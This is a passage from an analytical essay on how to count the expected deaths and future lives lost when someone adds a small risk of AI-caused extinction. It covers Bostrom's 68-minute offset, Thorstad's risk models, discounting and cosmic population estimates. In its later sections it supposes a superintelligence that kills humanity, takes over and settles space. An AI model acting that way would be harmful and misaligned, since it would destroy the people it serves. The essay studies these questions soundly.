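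Bostrom answered that he doesn't claim the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is his own view all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a fuller view, or one group in a "moral parliament" in which several moral theories share the votes, and that it is worth working out what each component implies. He also says in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its restricted perspective "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the recklessness of the conclusions while publishing them. The complaint about presentation is partly fair, since Bostrom's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding "if only living people count". The arithmetic is still useful for working out what would be best for living people if only the length and quality of their own lives mattered.

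### One microdoom and 68 minutes

For one contributor, the same trade-off is between a tiny extra risk and a tiny gain in time. One microdoom of extinction risk costs 8,000 expected deaths. If a successful superintelligence ended ordinary mortality, each day by which it came sooner would prevent 170,000 deaths. The time needed to offset the microdoom is therefore:

8,000 / 170,000 = 0.047 days, or about 68 minutes

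A contributor who added one microdoom and brought success forward by 68 minutes would cause no net expected deaths among people now alive. If they brought success forward by more than that, they would prevent more of these deaths than they caused. A safety measure that removed one microdoom but delayed success by two hours would cause more expected deaths among living people than it prevented.

Success has to come about an hour sooner for every microdoom. If 100,000 contributors share a 10% risk equally, together they would have to bring success forward by 12.9 years. Whether they do depends on what would happen otherwise. If none of them did the work, superintelligence might never arrive, but if they did the same work more slowly and carefully, it might arrive only a few years later and with a much lower risk.

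The calculation makes several assumptions:

- A successful superintelligence prevents every ordinary death, everywhere.
- Every future without extinction is a success. If extinction has a 10% chance and the other 90% are all successes, the 68 minutes become 75. If only half of those surviving futures bring the cure, they become about two and a half hours.
- One death counts the same as another, whatever the person's age.
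- The contributor's work really does bring success forward.

A delay between the launch and the cures wouldn't matter much. If the cures always took ten years to reach people, a launch 68 minutes earlier would still bring them 68 minutes earlier.

Nobody has measured how much time a typical contributor saves either, so the 68 minutes only illustrates how the gain and the risk compare and does not estimate anyone's effect. Both calculations should also make the same assumption about what would happen without the person. If a ready replacement brings their extra risk close to zero, it does the same to the time they save, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the risk for that reason and still credit them with the whole gain.

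### Forty years lost per death, or 1,400

The 8,000 deaths amount to 320,000 lost life-years if each person loses 40 years. But if superintelligence would otherwise have succeeded, each person loses 1,400 years, and the total is 11.2 million life-years.

The right baseline depends on what the contributor's decision changes. If it determines whether anyone ever builds superintelligence, each person superintelligence kills loses the 40 years they would have had without it. If superintelligence is coming anyway and the decision affects only whether it goes well, each loses 1,400 years. The long lives Bostrom assumes make a risky launch look attractive, but they also mean that a safety researcher who turns a failure into a success gives living people 35 times as many life-years as the usual figure of 40 per death suggests.

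Using different baselines for gains and losses gives wrong answers. If success comes one day sooner, 170,000 people gain 1,400 years each, or 238 million life-years in total. To offset a loss of 320,000 life-years, a contributor would then need to bring success forward by only two minutes. But this calculation counts 1,400 years for each person who gains and only 40 for each person who dies. In the 68-minute example, superintelligence arrives with or without the contributor, so 1,400 is the right number for both. The loss is then 11.2 million life-years, and the contributor again needs to bring success forward by 68 minutes.

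### Counting the same people over the same period

If S includes 10^16 future lives, the same microdoom costs 10 billion lives. Preventing 170,000 deaths a day would take 161 years to make up for that, and no individual could plausibly bring success forward by 161 years. The offset has vanished, although the contributor has done nothing different. (Some people take this as a reason to distrust the larger figure, since it swamps the interests of everyone alive.)

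Adding future people to the benefit side would hardly help the contributor, so counting them only on the harm side makes little difference, even though it might look like another case of mixing. Someone born in 500 years would grow up in a world without ageing whether success had come 68 minutes earlier or later. The extra speed benefits only people who would otherwise have died while waiting, whereas extinction affects every later generation.

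Counting future people can even make the benefit of longer lives smaller. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) explains that, on theories that judge outcomes only by total welfare, the choice between extending lives and replacing people with new ones depends only on which produces more welfare. Suppose the Earth can support 10 billion people at a time. Over 1,400 years, it could hold 10 billion people who each live for 1,400 years, or 20 successive generations of 10 billion who each live for 70. Both come to 14 trillion years of life. If those years are equally good, the longer lives don't increase total welfare. But they are an enormous improvement for the people alive at the start, who are the only people Bostrom's paper counts.

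An estimate must count harms and benefits for the same people over the same period. If it includes 8,000 expected deaths among the living, it must also include the living people whom AI might save. Counting 10 billion future lives also requires considering what AI would do for future people, including those who would never be born because others lived longer.

The rule also applies to people who defend AI development. If they count cures for people not yet born as a benefit, they should count those people's lives in the loss from extinction. For example, a developer could say that curing disease and ageing would prevent 62 million deaths a year, or 12.4 billion over the next two centuries, which is more than the 8 billion deaths that extinction would cause. But the 8 billion leaves out most of the patients in the second century, who haven't been born yet and whom extinction would prevent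 from ever living.

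## Counting the generations that would have lived on Earth

The generations figure is the number of people who live on Earth in a century multiplied by the number of centuries humanity survives. The number of people is fairly easy to estimate for the near future. If 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 73 years, there are about 11 billion lives per century. The number of centuries is much harder to estimate, and different assumptions can change the result by a factor of a million or more.

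### The estimate of 10^16 lives

In 2013 Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people can live on it sustainably. If each of them lives for 100 years:

10^9 people × 10^9 years / 10^2 years per life = 10^16 lives

A population of one billion is a cautious assumption, since it is only an eighth of today's. (Kent's 10^17 comes from the same calculation with 10 billion people.) The billion years is optimistic, because it is how long the planet could support people, and they would have to avoid extinction for 10 million centuries in a row to last that long.

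Bostrom accurately described the result as humanity's potential on Earth, but then used it as the expected loss from an existential catastrophe. He concluded that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth at least 10^16 × 10^-8 = 100 million lives.

### Allowing for extinction in later centuries

If someone prevents extinction in this century, humanity reaches the next one, but something else may end it there, so the next 10 million centuries are not guaranteed. The philosopher David Thorstad allows for this in *High risk, low reward* with the Simple Model, which assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. In an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad credits the model to Toby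 Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of all the centuries, each weighted by the chance of surviving it:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20%, this comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of human life.

S is the value lost if humanity goes extinct this century. If humanity survives, it has this century, worth v, and all later ones, with an expected value of v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. If it dies out, it has nothing, so S is v/r, or 5v when r is 20%.

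The table uses 10 billion lives per century for v, and a microdoom here is a one-in-a-million change in this century's risk.

| Risk in each century | S in lives | Expected loss from one microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 × 10^10 | 50,000 lives |
| 1% | 10^12 | 1 million lives |
| 0.1% | 10^13 | 10 million lives |
| One in a million | 10^16 | 10 billion lives |

The microdoom has to be a change in one century's risk. If r never falls, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so no contributor can change the probability of extinction over all time.

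A risk of 20% per century is pessimistic, but some people who study the subject give similar estimates. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by then at one in six, though this includes outcomes in which people survive. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the generations figure is only about six times the present-deaths figure.

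For S to reach 10^16, the risk has to be one in a million in every century. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000 for the next century. At that rate, S would be 10^14 even if people eliminated every danger of their own making. To reach 10^16, they would also have to make natural disasters 100 times less likely to end humanity.

Adding the 8 billion people now alive to any of these values of S would count them twice, because v/r already includes the present century. At a risk of 20%, it would raise S from 50 billion to 58 billion. To report deaths separately, one should split the 50 billion into 8 billion deaths and 42 billion lives that would never start. The error hardly matters when S is 10^13 or more, but it is noticeable when the risk is high.

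### Why a high continuing risk makes survival worth less

People who want more work on preventing extinction often argue that the risk is very high. In the Simple Model, a high risk weakens their case if it stays high. At 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving 50. Preventing extinction now would therefore give humanity only a few more centuries on average, compared with about a thousand centuries if the risk were 0.1%. In a blog post summarising his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad remarks that many people in this debate may have been arguing for their opponents' side.

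The two effects can cancel out. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% removes ten times as much risk as cutting it from 2% to 1%, but the future it protects is one-tenth as long, so both reductions are worth half a century.

The same thing happens to the contributor whose risk share is an equal part of the total. Suppose AI is the only danger and 100,000 people share the risk equally:

- If the risk is 10% per century, each person's Δp is 10^-6, S is 10^11, and the expected harm is 100,000 lives.
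- If the risk is 1% per century, each person's Δp is 10^-7, S is 10^12, and the expected harm is again 100,000 lives.

Under these assumptions, people who disagree about how dangerous AI is should still agree on the expected harm, which is one century's lives divided by the number of contributors. This result depends on later centuries being exactly as dangerous as this one. That is a strange assumption about AI, because people don't expect superintelligence to be invented anew every century.

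The size of r still matters when other parts of the model change. With r at 20%, a 10% cut in every century's risk, forever, is worth only five-ninths of one century. Later centuries might also be better than this one. If the next century is worth 2v, the one after it 3v, and so on, S becomes v/r^2. That is 25v at a risk of 20% and a million v at 0.1%, so S could reach 10^16 without the risk falling to one in a million. On Earth, though, most of the growth would have to come from better lives, because a thousandfold increase in population would mean 10 trillion people per century, which the planet could hardly support.

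### Three mistakes in larger estimates

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that large estimates of future lives usually go wrong in at least one of three ways.

**Treating a cut in one century's risk as a cut in all future risk.** Bostrom's 10^-8 only gives humanity a 10^-8 chance of 10^16 more lives if it is a cut in cumulative risk, meaning the probability of extinction at any time in the next billion years. People alive now can mainly affect the risk in their own century, and perhaps in a few after it. Thorstad worked out how safe each century would have to be for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting all 10 million centuries:

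(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8, so r ≈ 1.8 × 10^-6

He gives 1.6 × 10^-6, but his equation yields 1.8 × 10^-6. Either figure is about 100,000 times lower than 20%, so the apparently tiny improvement would require an enormous drop in risk that lasts for a billion years.

The argument is sound if the risk is the same in every century, but that assumption is disputed. Suppose humanity would have an even chance of lasting the full billion years if it survived this century. Then cutting this century's risk by 2 × 10^-8 would lower the cumulative risk by 10^-8, even if later centuries were no safer. Bostrom's sum would be too high by only a factor of two.

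Ignoring background risk overstates the value of preventing one kind of catastrophe, which is worth less if others are likely to kill everyone anyway. Thorstad's example is a 2017 study of biological threats by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In their most favourable case, with 0.02 such catastrophes expected per century, saving a year of life costs 12.5 cents.

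With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost per year of life rises to $50. If the money lowers only this century's biological risk, it rises to $250. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The spending could still be worthwhile, since many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, but it no longer looks hundreds of times better than those charities.

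If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, Bostrom's scenario of a billion people alive at a time gives 4 billion expected future lives, half the number of people alive today.

**Ignoring how populations change.** People may not have enough children to keep the population at 10 billion, even if the Earth can support that many for a very long time. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and now has about 2.3. Most demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which births settle at 1.66 per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe.

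One microdoom would then mean the loss of 20,000 to 30,000 future lives. This projection includes only people not yet born, so here one does have to add the 8,000 expected deaths among the living.

The projection assumes that people everywhere will keep having too few children to replace themselves for many centuries. Groups that have large families could eventually make up most of the population and reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that birth rates are also falling quickly in these groups, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. Both points are good evidence about the next century or two but much weaker evidence about the next thousand years, so an estimate of S should include some chance of a recovery. If there were a 10% chance that the population recovered to 10 billion and extinction risk stayed at 0.1% per century, that possibility alone would add about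 10^12 lives, about 30 times the projection's total.

### A dangerous period followed by safety

Many people who think the risk is high now don't expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations become able to destroy themselves before they learn to control their technology, and that those that learn in time are safe afterwards. He called the dangerous stage the "time of perils". The research organisation Rethink Priorities describes the idea as important among people concerned with existential risk.

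Thorstad agrees that it could rescue very large estimates. To model it, suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to a much lower level q for good. For a change in this century's risk, his formula gives:

S = (v/r) × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q)/q

The part before the plus sign is the value of the dangerous centuries. The rest is the value of the safe future, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries to reach it. With r at 20% and 10 billion lives per century, one microdoom costs:

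| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 810,000 lives | 180,000 lives | 50,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 8 million lives | 1.4 million lives | 50,000 lives |
| 0.01% | 80 million lives | 13 million lives | 52,000 lives |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not reach the safe period, so it makes little difference how safe that period is. *High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving, and it makes sense to spend a lot to improve those odds. If it lasts all year, they are almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the days they have.

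The risk must also stay low. Suppose it fell to 0.1% for ten centuries and then returned to 20% permanently. The future after the dangerous period would be worth about 14 centuries, compared with 999 if the risk stayed at 0.1%. A treaty or institution that made the world safer for a few hundred years would be valuable, but it would lead to far fewer than 10^16 lives.

Thorstad thinks that people who believe in such a fall haven't given good enough reasons for it, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. They say the risk is high now because technology has become so powerful, yet future technology will be more powerful still, which suggests that the risk could rise.

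One answer, from Sagan and Ord, is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes, for example, that it will become more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. If one of them came to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, and so at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. He thinks that is far too little to cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. His reply is useful against the claim that unity alone would be enough, but the risk need not fall in proportion to how much governments care about it. For example, a single effective ban on a dangerous technology could remove most of the risk it poses.

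Another answer, from economics, is that people should spend more on safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Leopold Aschenbrenner showed in a 2020 model that this can eventually push extinction risk towards zero. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for a dangerous period, but sees several problems with it. In the model, consumption causes the risk, whereas the main worries today are about technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to leave that spending to others. He also doubts that settling other planets would reduce the main risks soon enough.

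His paper does not evaluate the argument that matters most for a contributor to AI, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. He mentions in a footnote that a single AI-assisted power might manage all the other risks, but says the question is too difficult to address there.

A forum post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, addresses this in reply to him. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, so its cumulative risk grows every year. But the arrival of superintelligence may be a one-time risk. If people survive it, much of the danger from AI may be over, and a well-behaved superintelligence might also prevent other catastrophes. The post acknowledges that some risk could persist unless such a system gained a permanent advantage over its competitors. It puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a reader asked why 5% and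 not 0.5% or 50%, the author said it was just a subjective judgement, though 0.5% seemed too low.

Even a small chance like this has a very large effect on S. Suppose that, if humanity survives this century, the risk has a 5% chance of falling to one in a million per century and a 95% chance of staying at 20%. Then:

S = 0.05 × 10^16 + 0.95 × 5 × 10^10 ≈ 5 × 10^14 lives

One microdoom amounts to 500 million lives lost, 10,000 times as many as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. The safe possibility contributes more than half of S unless its probability is below about five in a million. High risk therefore makes the generations figure small only for someone who is almost certain that the risk will continue. A large figure isn't secure either, because the 500 million is proportional to the 5%, and nobody has any data from which to estimate that probability.

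### Discounting later lives

Economists usually give less weight to costs and benefits the later they occur, dividing them by a factor that grows every year. If the factor grows by 1% per year, after 1,500 years it is 1.01^1500, or about 3 million. A million people alive then would count for about a third of one person alive today.

A 1% rate is enough to eliminate the difference between the generations figure and the present-deaths figure. If 10 billion people are born every century, 100 million are born each year. Even if humanity never died out, all future births together would count for:

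100 million / 0.01 = 10 billion lives

With the 8 billion people now alive, S would be 18 billion, however many centuries followed.

It makes sense to discount future money because people can invest the money they have now, and because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is richer. Neither reason applies directly to a person's life or welfare. *High risk, low reward* separates two possible reasons to discount future lives and welfare. One is that the future people may never exist, because humanity may die out first. The other is pure time preference, the view that welfare matters less simply because it comes later.

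Discounting for extinction is uncontroversial among people who count future lives at all. It doesn't treat anyone as less important. At an extinction risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 3.5% chance of surviving another 1,500 years, so a million lives at that point count as 35,000 expected lives. If humanity does survive, each of those lives counts in full. The *Stern Review*, a report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which at 100 million births a year gives an S of about 10^11. A 1% yearly rate would make sense as a discount for extinction only if humanity had a 63% chance of dying out every century.

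Pure time preference is much harder to defend. Someone in the year 526 who discounted at 1% per year would have counted all 8 billion people alive today as less important than 2,700 of their own contemporaries. Most people today would think that person was wrong, and people living 1,500 years from now could say the same about us if we used that rate. Some philosophers defend caring more about people who are closer in time, much as people care more about their own families. That may justify some extra concern for the next few generations, but it less clearly justifies a fixed rate, which treats a person born 3,000 years from now as about three million times less important than one born 1,500 years from now.

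Thorstad points out that opponents of very large estimates may not need pure time preference, because a high continuing risk of extinction already reduces the weight of the distant future. But this argument works only if the risk stays high, and uncertainty about the rate again favours a larger S. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested that the Stern figure is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate of 0.1% per year, humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. At 0.01%, the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally plausible should average the two chances, which gives about 18%, far closer to Ng's result than to Stern's.

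The r in v/r already discounts for extinction, so applying the Stern rate as well would count the same risk twice.

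## Counting a future in space and in digital minds

The generations figure stops at about 10^16 or 10^17 lives because the Earth can hold only so many people and will stay habitable for only about another billion years. The cosmic figure drops both limits. It multiplies four quantities:

stars within reach × power per star × minds per unit of power × time

Astronomers can estimate the number of stars, their power and their lifetimes to within a few orders of magnitude, but the number of minds those stars could support is a guess. It is far higher for digital minds than for humans, who need food and living space.

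### From stars to 10^52 lives

Bostrom (2003) set out to estimate how many lives are lost while humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10^13 stars. One published design for a planet-sized computer would draw enough energy from a star to perform 10^42 operations per second, and Bostrom took the human brain to perform about 10^17. That gives:

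10^13 stars × 10^42 operations / 10^17 operations per mind = 10^38 minds

If each mind lives for 100 years, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer per second. Without digital minds, he assumed 10^10 people per star, which gives 10^23 people and a loss of more than 10^13 lives per second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same ratio, avoiding one microdoom is worth a delay of more than 1,000 years, compared with 68 minutes when only people now alive count.

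The 10^38 figure is a rate per century. To get a total, Bostrom considered all the matter that people could ever reach before the expansion of the universe carries it away, in the same 2013 paper where he estimated 10^16 lives on Earth. His footnotes give enough detail to rebuild the result. The reachable region has a radius of about 15 billion light-years and contains about 6 × 10^51 kg of ordinary matter. If stars make up about 1% of that, which appears to be his assumption, the region contains about 3 × 10^19 stars as massive as the Sun.

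- **Biological people:** One star in 1,000 has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years. That comes to 3 × 10^34 years of life, which Bostrom rounds to 10^34, or 10^32 lives of 100 years.
- **Digital minds:** Each star powers 10^25 minds for 5 billion years. That comes to 1.5 × 10^54 years of life, which he rounds to 10^54, or 10^52 lives.

Bostrom also says that 10^54 years of life would take 10^71 operations. He seems to have multiplied years by operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total should be about 3 × 10^78, though this doesn't change the number of lives.

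A year later, *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, raised the total to 10^58 digital lives, mostly because it assumed computers that use energy more efficiently.

Bostrom calls his totals lower bounds, but they are based on the assumption that there are no alien civilisations. One reader of the extract pointed out that expanding alien civilisations might leave humanity a much smaller share. Another suggested dividing by 1,000 "or something", which is a small correction to totals this large.

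Deciding what to count is a more awkward problem. Another reader noted that digital minds might be almost immortal, easy to copy, or so closely linked that no clear individuals exist. A mind that runs for a billion years is one life if we count minds, but 10 million if we count each century as a life, as in the published totals.

### An expected 10^30 lives

Bostrom's totals are estimates of how many lives are possible. To calculate an expected harm, we need the average number of lives across all the ways the future could go, including those in which nobody leaves the Earth. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated that average at about 10^30.

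He started with the Earth, where 11 billion lives per century for a million years make about 10^14 lives. The Sun gives out roughly two billion times as much power as the Earth receives, so he multiplied the population by two billion to get the number of people the Solar System could support. He assumed that each digital mind would use about 20 watts, as a human brain does, and that 1% of the Sun's output would be available to digital minds.

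| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |
| Reachable universe | 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^45 |
| Reachable universe, digital minds | 10^10 | 10^44 | 10^54 |

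With all of the Sun's power, Newberry's method would give about 10^25 digital minds per star, the same as Bostrom's estimate. Bostrom worked from computing speed, but he and Newberry both in effect assume a computer about as energy-efficient as a brain.

Newberry's entry for biological people in the Milky Way looks wrong. He says he multiplied the Solar System's 10^19 people by the Milky Way's 10^11 stars, which would be 10^30 lives per century, but he gives 10^25. His total should therefore be 10^41 instead of 10^36.

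The average of 10^30 is also hard to reconcile with the table. Newberry doesn't state the probabilities behind it, but he thinks it would be overconfident to believe that humanity will never leave the Solar System. If he gave biological settlement of the Milky Way a 1% chance, his estimate of 10^36 for that outcome would add 10^34 to the average, which is 10,000 times the average he gives. An average as low as 10^30 would also require the probability of digital minds across the Milky Way to be at most one in 10^15.

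Newberry then did the calculation for an extremely sceptical reader, who assigns a chance of one in 10,000 to settlement of the Solar System and no chance to anything further. This reader also expects digital minds to get only a trillionth of all resources, but to use them a billion times more efficiently than people do. Newberry's model gave 10^28 lives. Multiplying the inputs by hand gives 10^27 × 10^-4 = 10^23 biological lives, and digital minds add only a thousandth of that. Unless the model combines the inputs in a way he doesn't describe, the sceptic's answer should be 10^23, which is 100,000 times lower than the model's result but still a billion times his estimate for the Earth.

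Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting, whose median probability that a computer could in principle have subjective experience was 90%. They put the chance that someone will create such a computer by 2100 at 65%. People who study digital minds may be more inclined than others to think them possible, and a future with 10^34 conscious computers around other stars is much less likely than one conscious computer on Earth. But the survey makes it hard to justify a probability as low as one in 10^15 by calling digital minds absurd.

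### The largest scenario sets the average

Suppose someone is nearly sure that humanity will stay on Earth, and assigns these probabilities to four of Newberry's scenarios:

| Scenario | Total lives | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 90% | 9 × 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 9.9% | 10^26 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 0.1% | 10^33 |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^45 | One in a billion | 10^36 |

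The average is 10^36, and 99.9% of it comes from the scenario to which this person gives a one-in-a-billion chance. Lowering that chance to one in a trillion would divide the average by about 500, while lowering the probability of the Earth scenario from 90% to 50% would make no visible difference. If the person added a scenario with digital minds across the reachable universe, at one chance in 10^15, the average would rise to 10^39.

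So S depends on how unlikely a future someone is willing to count, and on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) recognise this problem in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that the effects of today's most important decisions on the far future matter more than their effects on the near future. They don't want this argument to depend only on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios, so they use three estimates of how many future lives to expect. Their main estimate is 10^24, which they consider the least that anyone could reasonably expect. The low estimate, 10^18, comes from a one-in-a-billion chance of biological people settling the Solar System. The restricted estimate, 10^14, leaves out space and digital minds.

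They then calculate how many lives $100 would save or make possible, using rough guesses about how much risk the money would remove. For comparison, $100 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives.

| Use of $100 | S = 10^24 | S = 10^18 | S = 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

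With the restricted estimate, malaria nets do better than asteroid detection and slightly better than pandemic preparation. Only AI safety does better than nets, and its estimate has the least evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. These assumptions imply a cost of $100 million per microdoom, but Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

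All of these totals depend on civilization surviving long enough to reach them, so background risk reduces them too. But a disaster on one planet is less likely to kill everyone if people live around many stars.

### A missing factor of ten billion

The best-known sentence about the cosmic figure contains an arithmetic mistake. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom gives the figure of 10^52 digital lives only a 1% chance of being correct. He then says that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is "worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives".

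The expected number of lives is 10^52 × 0.01 = 10^50. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20. The reduction is therefore worth:

10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

A hundred billion times a billion is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20, so the figure in the published sentence is too low by a factor of 10^10.

The mistake doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument, since the correct number supports it even more strongly. It does suggest how little anyone can judge such numbers by feel. With ordinary quantities, people catch many mistakes because the answer looks wrong. An error of the same size would reduce the contributor's 8,000 expected deaths to less than a millionth of one death, and any reader would notice. But 10^20 and 10^30 lives both seem enormous, as does the 10^25 in Newberry's table, which Greaves and MacAskill copied into their own. The only protection is to redo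 the calculation, and someone who finds 10^30 lives persuasive should ask whether 10^20 would have persuaded them any less.

### If AI replaces humanity

An asteroid that killed everyone would probably leave the Solar System without intelligent life, but an AI that did so would still be there. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the AI would therefore replace humanity instead of leaving the universe empty, so it would be a mistake to subtract the entire estimated value of the cosmic future.

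Greaves and MacAskill explain why the AI might have a large civilisation of its own. More resources help with almost any goal, from research to building the grandest possible temples, so a superintelligence that had taken over would have a reason to settle other star systems and create a large workforce. The workers might be AIs with experiences, in which case their welfare would count. They conclude that the expected number of future beings is very large even after an AI takeover.

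For extinction by AI, S is then a difference between two futures:

S = value of the future with humans − value of the future with AI successors

Suppose the human future would contain 10^30 good lives, and the AI would create either 10^30 minds or none. The table below counts the 8 billion deaths as a loss in every row, but they are too small to show in most rows.

| What follows extinction | Value of the AI future | S |
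|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or machines that feel nothing | 0 | 10^30 |
| Minds with lives half as good as human ones | 5 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^29 |
| Minds with equally good lives | 10^30 | 8 × 10^9 |
| Minds with lives twice as good | 2 × 10^30 | −10^30 |
| Minds whose lives are as bad as human ones are good | −10^30 | 2 × 10^30 |

If the successors' lives are exactly as good as human ones, only the present deaths remain, and one microdoom again costs 8,000 lives.

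The usual reply is that successors' value depends on what they experience and want, not on their mere existence. An AI that wanted paperclips would make workers that were good at producing them, and it would have no reason to make those workers happy or conscious unless that helped. Humans care about their own welfare and often about other people's, so a future they control seems more likely to contain good lives. Some philosophers think that getting what one wants is good even without any feeling. On that view, a universe full of paperclip-makers that got what they wanted could have some value, though other philosophers would give it none.

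Barnett's point is strongest against people who use the largest cosmic figures, because nearly all of the lives in those figures are digital. Someone who starts from 10^52 future lives has already accepted that digital minds count, and can't dismiss the AI's successors for being digital. They have to explain why digital minds made by humans would have better lives than the AI's successors. People might create most of their digital minds to do work, with little thought for how those minds feel.

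But the argument rarely makes S small. S would fall from 10^30 to 10^16 only if the two futures matched in value to within one part in 10^14, and there is no reason to expect such a close match. If the successors' lives were 1% worse, S would still be 10^28. The argument does make the sign of S uncertain, because S is negative whenever the successors do better than humans would have done.

Including digital minds also affects which events count as extinction. Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, rather than as a biological species. By that definition, humanity survives if an AI kills every person and continues to exist. Whether this is still an existential catastrophe depends on how good the successors' future is.

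### Futures between very good and worthless

The table gives the human future a fixed value of 10^30 good lives. Bostrom has suggested that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, argues that likely futures are probably not so sharply divided.

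One reason to expect a sharp division is that any reasonably good civilisation might eventually work out what is valuable and pursue it. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who learns what is good and doesn't care, or who avoids learning it so as not to change. Another is that extremely rich people may run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on doing good. But some people want to own more than everyone else, however much that is, and others would spend the rest on building more and more temples to their god.

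A different defence is that the best use of a star might be thousands of times better than an ordinary use, in which case any future short of the best would be close to worthless by comparison. The paper takes no position on this and gives weak evidence on both sides. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests a few experiences might be far better than the rest. On the other hand, senses such as sight and hearing respond less and less to each increase in a stimulus.

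Even if the best uses of space are thousands of times better than other uses, different groups might control different parts of it. Suppose a future devoted entirely to good lives would contain 10^30 of them. If the groups that want good lives control 30% of the stars and the other groups produce nothing of value, the future is worth 3 × 10^29 good lives. If another 10% of the stars hold lives as bad as the good lives are good, the future is worth 2 × 10^29.

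Dividing S by three or five hardly matters in a dispute over dozens of orders of magnitude. More importantly, Δp × S leaves out part of a person's effect, because someone can make the surviving future better or worse without changing the chance of survival. The paper gives the example of a world government that would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. The government would reduce the expected value from 99% to 95% of the original future's value, even though it would eliminate the risk of extinction.

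The same could be true of the contributor to AI. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and the person's work makes the surviving future worse by one part in 100,000, for instance by helping a less responsible company to gain power. The expected loss is 0.9 × 10^-5 × S, nine times the loss from one microdoom. These inputs are invented, as is the figure of one microdoom, but counting only extinction amounts to assuming that the other effect is zero.

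### More suffering than good

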